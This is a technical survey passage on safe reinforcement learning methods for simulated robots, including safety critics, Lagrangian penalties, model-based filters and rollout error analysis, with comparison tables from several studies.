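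Before learning a task, the Recovery RL agent trains on recorded transitions that include violations. In a task where a simulated arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 20,000 such transitions, although 1,000 were enough for good results. Skipping this training hurt performance much more than freezing the safety critic and recovery policy during the task. Collecting the transitions meant causing violations, but this could be done under supervision.

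Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations in six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method. Recovery RL achieved a ratio 2 to 20 times that of the best competing method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The safety critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not avoid the violation. In the two block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned transition model did much better than one without a model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensated for errors in the safety critic.

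### Penalties that adjust themselves

Two other competing methods apply Lagrangian relaxation to a limit on risk, using an adjustable penalty weight λ as in constrained MDPs. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' plain version, the agent updates its policy to increase reward minus λ times the safety critic's output. SQRL adds its action filter to the same scheme.

The other is Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), introduced by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018). It subtracts the penalty from the reward at each step and trains an ordinary critic on the result. The penalty weight λ changes more slowly than the policy, which gives the policy time to adapt to each new value. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost also satisfies it. The agent learns from samples and does not need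 the transition probabilities. The proof covers only the final policy and does not limit the number of violations during training.

Tessler and colleagues also showed why a fixed penalty is hard to choose. They trained six simulated robots to keep their average torque below 25 per cent. With λ = 0.1, one walking robot used 13.6 per cent, but the humanoid used 28.5 per cent. When λ was raised to 100, the humanoid's torque rose to 30.5 per cent and its reward fell from about 1,152 to 119. With RCPO, three robots met the limit and the other three exceeded it by less than two percentage points. An excess that small may be acceptable if the constraint limits wear on a motor, but not if it limits collisions with pedestrians.

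The best argument for all these methods is that errors in a transition model cannot affect them. Suppose an SMBPO agent in world A has an ensemble that wrongly predicts a return from "committed" to "cruise". Nine tenths of the data that train its critic are imagined, and in those data going fast appears to be worth 10. The agent repeats the mistake thousands of times before it meets any contrary evidence. An agent without a model can still estimate the risk badly, but it learns only from transitions that really occurred.

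A safety critic also has an easier prediction problem than a transition model, because it outputs a single number for each state and action, while the model has to predict the whole next state. The difference is greatest when the state is a camera image. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the dynamics often can't be specified exactly in such cases. However, a safety critic can learn that "fast" is dangerous in world A only after a crash there, whereas SMBPO's models might generalise from safer situations.

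### The comparison on four robots

Thomas and colleagues ran their experiment in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They earned reward for moving forward and lost a little for large actions. A violation, which ended the episode, occurred when the half-cheetah's head touched the ground or when one of the other robots fell over.

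The standard versions of three of these tasks give a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it so that the reward would not already encourage safety. They also removed contact forces from the observations of the ant and the humanoid because these forces are difficult to model. This helped SMBPO, which no longer had to predict the hardest part of the state.

The tests compared SMBPO with Lagrangian relaxation, SQRL, RCPO and the model-free version of Recovery RL, using the code that Thananjeyan and colleagues had published. They also included plain MBPO, which is SMBPO with C = 0, and a version of MBPO with the bonus for staying upright restored. Each algorithm ran five times with different random seeds.

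The main results are curves of return against the cumulative number of violations, averaged over the five runs. Thomas and colleagues conclude that SMBPO performed as well as or better than the model-free methods "with a fraction of the violations". The violations did not fall to zero, which is unsurprising because the agent began with random actions and its models were least accurate early on, when it had seen little data.

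Plain MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but caused more violations, so a learned model without the penalty was not enough to keep the robots safe. The comparison also shows that SMBPO did not have fewer violations than the methods without a model only because it learned in fewer real steps and so had fewer chances to fall.

The model's contribution is harder to judge. Thomas and colleagues did not test soft actor-critic with the same penalty C and no model, which would have been the natural comparison, although Thananjeyan and colleagues had used a similar fixed-penalty method as a baseline in their own study. SMBPO also had more prior information, because it could check any imagined state against the designer's list, while the safety critics learned only from labels on transitions that had occurred. Thomas and colleagues do not describe giving the baselines the recorded violations that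 had been so important for Recovery RL.

Thomas and colleagues tuned the safety critics in Recovery RL and SQRL by Thananjeyan and colleagues' procedure, choosing γ_risk from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the risk threshold from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a violation is certain to occur in k steps, an exact critic gives it a risk of γ_risk to the power k, so these settings determine how early the two methods' filters can react.

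| Robot | γ_risk | Risk threshold | Earliest reaction to a certain violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps before |
| Half-cheetah | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps before |
| Ant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps before |
| Humanoid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step before |

With the humanoid's settings, an exact safety critic would let the robot take an action that makes a fall inevitable two steps later. No combination of settings in the tuning range would have let a filter react more than four steps ahead, while SMBPO's rollouts covered ten steps. The critics' short horizons may reflect a real weakness of the method, because a higher γ_risk makes their estimates include more of the risk from the policy's own later unsafe actions. But the experiment still compared a long forecast with very short ones, so it doesn't show how well a safety critic with a longer horizon would have done.

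In a second test, Thomas and colleagues fixed C at several values instead of recalculating it. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. In theory, raising C above the threshold does not change the best policy, but such an effect can still arise while an agent is learning. Averaging over the ensemble makes it more likely, because a larger C lets a minority of pessimistic models change the decision. Some of the fixed values may also have been below the threshold. In either case, the formula for C is better treated as a starting point than as the correct setting for SMBPO.

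The experiment supports only the claim that, in these four tasks, a learned model combined with a penalty gave a better trade-off between return and violations than the model-free methods as they were tuned. Five runs per algorithm are too few to estimate how often rare failures occur. Single runs of SMBPO also took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

### A safety filter based on Q-learning

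Later work on model-free safety has focused on filters that can protect any task policy. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) object that SMBPO assumes a violation follows an irrecoverable state within a fixed horizon, and that errors in its model can make it classify unsafe states as safe. They train a separate Q-function for safety, with a penalty that grows during an episode.

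At each safe step, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher the further it is from the unsafe region. If it enters that region at step t, it receives

−1 / [γᵗ(1 − γ)]

Discounting to the start of the episode multiplies this penalty by γᵗ, which cancels the penalty's own factor of γ⁻ᵗ, so the penalty is worth −1/(1 − γ) however late it comes. The discounted rewards collected before it always total less than 1/(1 − γ). Irrecoverable states therefore have negative values and safe states have positive ones, and the designer does not need to know H∗. In world A, with γ = 0.9 and a safety reward of 1 in "cruise", choosing "fast" at the start is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

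The filter allows a proposed action if its safety Q-value is above a threshold, which is zero in theory, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest safety Q-value. Sue and colleagues prove that this keeps the system in the safe set. In one line of the proof, they wrongly treat the reward for entering an irrecoverable state as negative, but the conclusion still holds because the later penalty outweighs that reward.

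The exponential growth found earlier remains under the growing penalty. At γ = 0.99, entering the unsafe region at step 500 incurs a penalty of about 15,200, almost the same as the one-off penalty needed for a failure horizon of 500 steps. Sue and colleagues limit the penalty by fixing a maximum episode length. This partly replaces H∗, since a failure that would occur after the episode ends does not appear in the data.

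The proof also requires the exact optimal Q-function, so it has the same limitation as Lemma 3.1. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for an approximate Q-function, and suggest raising the threshold to leave a margin.

The test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal behind a forbidden region. The table gives averages over ten runs. Safety is the share of 100 test episodes that lasted to the end without a violation.

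| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Lagrangian relaxation | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
| Q-learning filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return among the methods that were always safe, after Sue and colleagues had tuned its threshold to 67.38. They evaluated only the finished policies, without counting violations during training, and did not include SMBPO, so the experiment does not test their objections to SMBPO.

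A second test used a soft robotic limb that bends when electric current heats its metal coils. Training directly on the limb would have been inefficient, so Sue and colleagues recorded random movements, fitted a simulator to them and trained the filter in it. The simulator, a learned transition model, had a root-mean-square error of about 15 degrees, while the limb had to stay within 30 degrees. The filter kept the limb within this limit only after Sue and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative. The filter runs without a model, but errors in the model used for training still affected it.

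### Training behind a perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filters need not interfere with learning, though people commonly worry that they do. It defines a perfect filter as one that leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

If training starts in a safe state, such a filter prevents all violations, whatever actions the task policy proposes. The best policy in the filtered environment also earns the same return as the best safe policy in the original one. The filter does not change safe actions, so safe policies earn the same return as before, and it makes every other policy safe. An algorithm that normally converges to an optimal policy can do so here without a safety penalty or any knowledge of the filter.

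The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which is difficult to build when the dynamics are unknown. In the cruise example, the filter must block "fast" in world A and allow it in world B, so building it requires knowing which world the agent is in.

Oh and colleagues trained approximate filters in a simulator, using model-free reinforcement learning to find a fallback policy and estimate which states are safe. They then trained a simulated car to reach a goal among pillars and, in a second task, to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They compared soft actor-critic with each of two filters against soft actor-critic alone and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for constrained MDPs, with five runs per method.

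The first filter checked the learned safety value of a state. It led to fewer violations than either unfiltered method but did not prevent them all, because the learned values contained errors. The second filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop without a violation. No run with this filter had a violation. On the circle task, the car also learned faster and reached a higher return than with the other methods, probably because the filter kept it from wasting time on attempts that ended at the wall. The violation counts cover the training of the task policy but not the earlier training of the filters.

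The filter that prevented every violation queried the simulator before each action, using it as a transition model, so its guarantee depends on the real car behaving like the simulated one. Oh and colleagues nevertheless describe their approach as model-free because neither the task policy nor the fallback policy plans with a model.

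## Simulation tests of later model-based methods

SMBPO averages the predictions of its ensemble, so it can overlook a crash that only a few of its models predict. Later model-based methods respond to uncertainty more directly, either by raising the predicted cost of uncertain actions or by treating uncertain regions as unsafe. Many also replace the fixed penalty C with one that the agent adjusts during training.

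### Adding uncertainty to the cost

An agent that plans with a learned model can respect a cost limit in the model and still exceed it in reality. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by raising the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. They start from a constrained MDP with cost limit d and replace the cost of each step, c(s, a), with

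c(s, a) + γβu(s, a)

Here u is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action, and β bounds the expected future cost. If each step costs between 0 and 1, β = 1/(1 − γ) is large enough. Ma and colleagues prove that a policy's true cost is never higher than its inflated cost in the model, so a policy that meets the limit with inflated costs also meets it in reality. This bound adds up the errors only at the states the policy visits in the model, while the simulation lemma uses the model's largest error anywhere.

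For a problem with S states and A actions, they calculate u from the number of times n that the agent has tried each state-action pair:

u = √[ (S/8n) · ln(4SA/δ) ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that meets the inflated limit is then safe. A slightly larger u covers all the policies the agent tries during training. Both formulas are extremely conservative. On a grid with 64 states and four actions, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, even after 10,000 trials of each state-action pair, the formula above still adds 8.5 to the cost of every step, although no step can cost more than 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that can meet such a limit.

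Their practical algorithm, Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), therefore uses a simpler charge of κ/√n and adjusts the weight κ after each episode:

κ ← κ + α(J − d)

J is the observed cost, α is a step size, and κ never falls below zero. For example, if an episode's cost is 162 and the limit is 152, a step size of 0.01 raises κ by 0.1. This makes the method usable but removes the guarantee, because κ may be too small until the agent has exceeded the limit.

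Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells, with 30 rounds of 500 samples each. They counted a violation whenever a policy's expected cost exceeded the limit. CAP had no violations on any grid, and its final policies were nearly optimal. Without the penalty for uncertainty, the agent also found nearly optimal policies, but it had the most violations during training. Fixed values of κ were too low for some grids and too high for others. The results support adjusting κ, but they do not test the theorem, which requires a much larger penalty.

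For larger problems, CAP chooses actions with the constrained cross-entropy method. The agent samples many action sequences and uses its model to predict the reward and cost of each. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, it keeps the ones among them with the highest predicted rewards. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest predicted costs. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept, and repeats the process several times before acting.

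In one test, a simulated half-cheetah had to run at no more than half the speed of an unconstrained expert. Ma and colleagues compared CAP with two model-free methods for constrained problems, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS.

| Method | Real steps | Return | Final cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 98 | 0 of 100 |
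| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 100,000 | 456 | 85 | 0 of 100 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |

The model-free methods had no violations in their first 100,000 steps only because they had not yet learned to run. By the time they ran about as well as CAP, one had exceeded the limit in 11 per cent of its episodes and the other in 20 per cent.

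CAP did less well in a racing game with camera images, where the car was never supposed to skid. The car skidded in about 93 of 200 episodes with CAP, in 172 of the first 200 with FOCOPS, and in 101 with PPO-Lagrangian, though that method never learned to drive.

The half-cheetah test also used a weak measure of uncertainty. CAP took the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicted for the next state, which reflects the noise each model predicts, not how much the models disagree. If two models had predicted different next states, each with a small standard deviation, their disagreement would have added almost nothing to the cost. In the racing game, CAP did measure disagreement.

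### Lagrange multipliers as adjustable penalties

CAP adjusts a charge for uncertainty. Many other methods adjust a penalty on the cost itself, as RCPO does, by means of a Lagrange multiplier λ. If J_r is a policy's expected return and J_c its expected total cost, the agent improves the policy to increase

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

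The multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost. The designer does not need to know the failure horizon or the range of rewards, which determine the fixed penalty in Lemma 3.1.

In the cruise example, an agent trained this way can keep crashing forever. Suppose every run starts in "cruise" in world A, a crash has a cost of 1, and the agent already knows the dynamics. Going fast earns 1.9, going slow earns nothing, and discounting reduces the penalty for the crash to 0.81λ. The agent therefore goes fast until λ exceeds about 2.346.

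Let the limit be d = 0.1, or one crash in ten runs on average, and let η = 0.1. Each crash then raises λ by 0.09, so the agent crashes 27 times before it first goes slow. Each safe run lowers λ by 0.01. After nine safe runs, "fast" looks better again, and the agent crashes in the tenth run. This cycle repeats forever, so the agent then meets the limit exactly.

With d = 0, safe runs no longer lower λ, and only crashes raise it. The agent crashes 24 times and then never again, because λ has become a large enough fixed penalty. Crashes in imagined rollouts do no harm, which is a good reason to combine the multiplier with a learned model. But λ will rise in these rollouts only if the model predicts the crashes.

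An average can also hide large differences between episodes. An agent with no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25 on average cost per episode.

### World models with a cost limit

A world model is a learned transition model that typically predicts a compressed description of the state, which makes it practical for camera images. LAMBDA (2022) and SafeDreamer (2024) were early methods that combined such models with a cost limit. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), LAMBDA used a Bayesian world model to account for uncertainty. SafeDreamer extended an existing world model, Dreamer, with the constrained cross-entropy method and a policy trained by an augmented Lagrangian. The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with an additional penalty that pushes the policy harder towards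 the limit.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that most model-based methods, including LAMBDA, pursue reward without trying to find out which other policies are safe. The best policy may be outside the set the agent can currently show to be safe, and an agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data it needs to extend that set.

ActSafe therefore explores for a fixed number of episodes before it maximises reward. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe, for example from a simulator or demonstrations. It keeps all transition models consistent with the data and calculates each policy's cost under the worst of them. In each exploration episode, it runs the safe policy that leads through the most uncertain states. As the uncertainty shrinks, ActSafe can add new policies to the safe set, provided they are close enough to a safe policy that their cost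 must also stay below the limit.

As and colleagues prove that if a Gaussian process gives a calibrated model and the dynamics are smooth enough, then with high probability every policy ActSafe runs meets the cost limit. They also prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. However, the test for whether two policies are close is very strict. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that cost at most 1 each, the random noise in the dynamics has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the constants that limit how fast costs and dynamics can change are both 1. Changing every action by 0.001 then counts as a possible cost increase of about 100, the highest total cost an episode can have.

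The practical version of ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with a neural world model such as Dreamer. As and colleagues report significantly fewer violations on standard benchmarks, including tasks with camera images. However, the theorem covers a neural model only if the model is calibrated.

Latyshev and colleagues deal with model error by limiting how much the agent relies on planning. Their method, SPOWL, trains a safe policy with an augmented Lagrangian and plans three steps ahead with a world model. It carries out the planned action only if its critics estimate that the action is at least as good as the policy's own in both reward and cost. In their tests, more than 60 per cent of actions came from planning.

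The planner looks for sequences whose predicted reward is no lower, and whose predicted cost is no higher, than the average for sequences from the current policy. It has no fixed cost threshold. Latyshev and colleagues had found fixed thresholds hard to set because low ones stopped the agent from exploring, while higher ones led to many more violations. With a three-step horizon, even a threshold of one violation per plan could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

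SPOWL was tested on seven tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, push objects or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table gives the return and cost per episode after 5 million real steps. TD-MPC2, the method SPOWL builds on, ignores safety. The last column gives SPOWL's average cost per training step multiplied by the number of steps.

| Task | SPOWL: return / cost | SafeDreamer: return / cost | TD-MPC2: return / cost | SPOWL: total cost in training |
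|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 66,500 |
| Point robot, goal 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 140,000 |
| Point robot, pushing | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 51,500 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 134,500 |
| Car, goal 1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 56,500 |
| "Doggo" robot, goal 1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 143,000 |
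| Ant robot, goal 1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 137,500 |

SPOWL's final policies had low costs and high returns, but the agent accumulated a large total cost during training. TD-MPC2's total was only 2.3 to 5.9 times as high. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training and want to reduce them in future work.

SafeDreamer had a lower final cost than SPOWL in five of the seven tasks, and a lower cost during training in five. In several of the tasks it earned almost no reward, so its low cost there may partly reflect a robot that barely moved and therefore met few hazards. The comparison may also disadvantage SafeDreamer, since Latyshev and colleagues gave every method numerical observations, while they describe SafeDreamer's earlier results as coming from image-based tasks. With the ant robot, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data properly,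 because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's episodes can end sooner.

### Imagined safety in hierarchical learning

Model errors build up over long rollouts, so the same three researchers, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), split long tasks into short ones in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, ITES, a high-level policy sets nearby subgoals and a low-level policy moves the robot towards them. A learned cost model estimates whether a state is safe. The high-level policy uses this model to choose safe subgoals, and a Lagrange multiplier penalises subgoals with high expected costs.

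The low-level policy learns from imagined rollouts. For each update, the agent picks a random number of steps, uses the model to simulate moving that far towards the subgoal, and checks whether the last state is safe. Gorbov and colleagues found that adding up the costs over the whole rollout made training less stable. They also tested a version without subgoals, limiting its rollouts to ten steps because the model's predictions diverged over longer ones. This version had higher costs than ITES.

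ITES was run five times on each task. On a C-shaped maze, a simulated ant controlled by ITES reached the goal in 88 per cent of test episodes, while one controlled by SafeDreamer never reached it. A hierarchical method with a Lagrange multiplier but no imagined safety checks succeeded about as often as ITES, so most of the difference came from the subgoals. ITES had 42 per cent less safety cost than that method, which is better evidence for the value of the checks than its success rate.

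Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES consistently met its cost limits across runs. In the C-shaped maze, the limit was 25 and the average cost was 15.2, with a spread of 17.3. If the spread is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 cannot have a standard deviation above about 14.

The learned cost model is another source of error. SMBPO can check an imagined state against the designer's list, but ITES first has to learn which states are costly. Before training, ITES fits its models to data from 30,000 random steps. In the maze, the cost model then recognised only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states, and it took about 500,000 training steps to become reasonably accurate. Until then, the imagined checks could approve many hazardous states.

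### Treating uncertain regions as unsafe

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which trains a safety filter to avoid both failures and uncertain predictions. It uses an ensemble of models to estimate how much uncertainty about the next state comes from a lack of data. State-action pairs for which this estimate is below a threshold form the certain set, and the filter treats leaving this set as a failure. In the cruise example, an agent that has only gone slow would be uncertain about "committed", so the filter would block "fast" even if most of the models predicted a safe return to "cruise".

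The agent repeats four steps:

1. It fits the ensemble to all the real data it has.
2. It trains the filter entirely in imagined rollouts, until the filter no longer gets better at keeping the system safe.
3. It trains a task policy behind the filter, using both imagined rollouts and 40,000 new real steps.
4. It adds the new real data to the old, which can enlarge the certain set and make the next filter less restrictive.

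The filter does not respond to task rewards. It receives 1 for every step in the safe and certain region, and −1/(1 − γ) when it leaves, which ends the rollout. A rollout that leaves after T steps is therefore worth

(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, leaving after 10 steps is worth about −81, leaving after 500 steps is worth about 99, and never leaving is worth 100. Staying is best however long failure takes. In Lemma 3.1's terms, r_min equals r_max, so no task reward could make a late failure worthwhile, and the designer can choose the penalty without knowing the failure horizon. But a failure 500 steps away lowers the value by only about 1 per cent, a difference that a neural network may not detect.

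The filter divides the possible actions into a permitted and a forbidden part with a flat boundary, rather than judging a single action. If the task policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. A small penalty for restrictiveness helps prevent the filter from forbidding more than necessary. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still worked well, but the agent performed worse on its task. The flat boundary suits control-affine dynamics, and Eisele and colleagues leave an extension to other systems for future work.

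Dyna-SAuR was tested on two tasks, with ten random seeds per method. In CartPole, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. It failed if it left the track or the pole tilted more than about 24 degrees. Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motor commands, failed if its body rose or sank too far or leaned too much. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian; DH-RL, an earlier method that learns a filter without a dynamics model; and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based method without safety measures.

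Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than every baseline on both tasks, with at most one failure per seed on CartPole. It also had the highest return of the safe methods on CartPole and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned higher returns on both tasks but failed far more often. It started with the same data as Dyna-SAuR and used the same kind of model, so the difference in failures must come mainly from the filter.

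These failure counts begin after the agent has had a lot of experience. Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 recorded interactions on CartPole and 4 million on Walker. Eisele and colleagues collected them without safety constraints, using stabilising controllers with a lot of added random movement. They first let PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL practise for the same number of steps, without counting failures. The results therefore apply to safe learning after a dangerous phase of data collection, or to cases where suitable records already exist. The agent also learned behaviour that was missing from the records, including a walking gait.

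The method needed so much data on Walker because the filter permits a range of actions at once, and the model has to be accurate for all of them. The robot performed well on Walker from the start but then stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method does not explore efficiently when there are many state variables. A filter that treats uncertainty as failure keeps the agent away from the states where it could learn most, unless data collected nearby reduces the model's uncertainty about them.

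The method's safety also depends on how accurately it estimates uncertainty. Eisele and colleagues checked this estimate on CartPole in two slices of the state space and found that every prediction in the certain set was accurate. They did not repeat the check for Walker, where the ensemble has to cover a much larger space.

### Planning with a given safety model

A learned model can also be useful when safety does not depend on it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) assumes that the designer provides a fallback controller that is always safe and a list of possible next states for every action. With these, the shield can rule out every violation, and the learned model only helps the agent choose among safe actions.

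The agent uses Dyna-Q, which adds imagined transitions to Q-learning. Before each move, the shield checks whether the current policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, the agent makes a temporary copy of the nearby Q-values and updates it with imagined moves, replacing any unsafe move as the shield would. It then acts on the updated copy.

Jin and colleagues trained the agent on small grids and then changed the layout. Without a shield, the agent collided with new obstacles that blocked its usual path. A simpler shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented the collision but left the agent stuck. By looking one step further ahead, the new shield found a way around, and over several starting points its paths were about 6 per cent longer than the shortest possible. If the learned model is wrong, the agent may take a longer path or get stuck, but it will not crash as long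 as the designer's safety model is right.

### Comparing the results

The figures from these studies can't be combined into one ranking because the studies use different definitions of a violation and different assumptions about what the agent knows at the start.

| Method | What counts as a violation | What the agent starts with |
|---|---|---|
| SMBPO | Entering a state on the designer's list | The list and some random steps |
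| CAP | Exceeding a cost limit | Data from a random policy |
| ActSafe | Exceeding an expected-cost limit | At least one safe policy |
| SPOWL | Each unit of cost, with a target near zero | An untrained policy |
| ITES | Exceeding an average-cost limit of 25 to 200 | 30,000 random steps |
| Dyna-SAuR | Entering a failure state | 30,000 or 4 million recorded steps |
| Dyna-Q shield | Leaving a set of safe states | A complete safety model and a fallback controller |

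Even results from the same benchmark can be misleading when papers use different cost limits. In Safety-Gymnasium's first goal task for the point robot, ITES had a return of 19.6 and an average cost of 32.8, while SPOWL had a return of 26.9 and a cost of 1.5. Gorbov and colleagues count the ITES result as safe because they set the limit at 40. Latyshev and colleagues aimed for almost no cost with SPOWL, and by their standard the ITES result would clearly fail. Because ITES only had to keep its cost below 40, the gap does not show which method would be better at a common limit.

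The two papers also report identical figures, including the spread, for SafeDreamer on this task and on the first goal task for the car, so its poor results there count as only one piece of evidence. SafeDreamer's zero cost on the car task looks better than any other method's in either paper, but its return was only 6.6, compared with 31.3 for SPOWL. A cost figure is hard to interpret without the return, because the easiest way to avoid hazards in these tasks is to stand still.

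## Measurements of where learned models go wrong

Returns and violation counts measure a whole algorithm, so they rarely show whether a crash came from a wrong prediction, a rollout that ended too early or a badly trained critic. Some researchers have separated these causes by comparing a model's predictions with what actually happened. Others have replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged, which sometimes made the resulting policies much worse.

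### Errors that build up during a rollout

In a rollout, a learned model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so every step after the first starts from a slightly wrong state. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the system magnifies existing errors by 10 per cent per step, as a falling pole might. The total error is 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after 50. If the system instead shrinks existing errors by 10 per cent per step, the total never exceeds 0.1. The predicted states may also drift away from the training data. Predictions there are less accurate, so the error then grows faster than in these calculations.

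MBPO, the algorithm SMBPO extends, keeps its rollouts short for this reason. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) began by deriving a guarantee that each round of training improves the policy. Their analysis was so pessimistic that it always favoured real data from older policies over model data from the current one. The analysis justified using the model only after they added a measured estimate of how well the model generalises. In practice, they started short rollouts from states the agent had visited in the real environment.

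*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the agent's real data determine where the model is accurate and also supply the starting states for rollouts. Longer rollouts can go further from these data, but how far they can safely go varies across the state space. The paper's method, MACURA, therefore adapts its rollouts to where the model seems reliable.

SMBPO and many other methods draw one model at random from an ensemble for each step of a rollout. According to *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this exaggerates the system's randomness, because disagreement between the models adds to the real noise. For example, if the real noise has a variance of 1 per step and the models' predictions differ with a variance of 0.25, each imagined step has a variance of 1.25. In a safety problem, the extra spread could produce imagined crashes that would not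 happen in the real system, or imagined escapes from states that are irrecoverable.

The paper's remedy is a rollout method called Infoprop, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, explain as a way of treating the models' predictions as noisy measurements of the same truth. Infoprop combines the predictions into one distribution and pulls each imagined state towards its mean by the factor

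K = noise variance / (noise variance + variance from disagreement)

In the example, K is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Infoprop moves a state that lands 1 above the mean to 0.8 above it, then adds random noise with variance (1 − 0.8) · 1 = 0.2. Over many draws, the total variance is 0.8² · 1.25 + 0.2 = 1, which equals the variance of the real noise. In a test on a one-dimensional random walk, Infoprop's rollouts closely matched the real spread, while ordinary rollouts clearly overestimated it.

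The random part that Infoprop adds back also measures how much information the model has lost. Infoprop ends a rollout if this loss is too large at a single step, which usually means the rollout has left the familiar region. It also ends the rollout when the sum of the losses passes a second threshold, because many small errors can make a long rollout inaccurate even if it stays in the familiar region.

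These rules are relevant to the error term in the safety proofs. Unlike the simulation lemma, the bound that Frauenknecht and colleagues use depends only on the largest error in the region where the agent relies on the model, so a model that is very inaccurate elsewhere can still be useful. But the agent has to identify the reliable region from how much the ensemble's models disagree, and Infoprop's correction assumes that the models are unbiased there. If they all err in the same direction, combining them does not remove the error.

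### Values at the end of a rollout

When a rollout stops early, the agent has to rely on the critic's estimate of the last imagined state's value, and that estimate can be badly wrong. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data.

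A state is edge-of-reach if a rollout can arrive there on its last step but no policy can get there sooner. The agent uses the value of such a state to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the edge-of-reach state's own value, which can therefore be anything. Since the policy favours actions with high values, it leads the agent towards edge-of-reach states whose values the critic overestimates. Later updates then spread the overestimate to other states.

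To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in MOBILE, a leading method, with the true simulator but kept the short rollouts. MOBILE lowers the reward wherever its model is uncertain, and the true simulator has no uncertainty, so this penalty disappears. The table gives average scores over six runs, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from that policy's earlier training, and "medium-expert" data from both the partly trained policy and an expert. The last column shows scores for RAVL, the method that Sims and colleagues propose.

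| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
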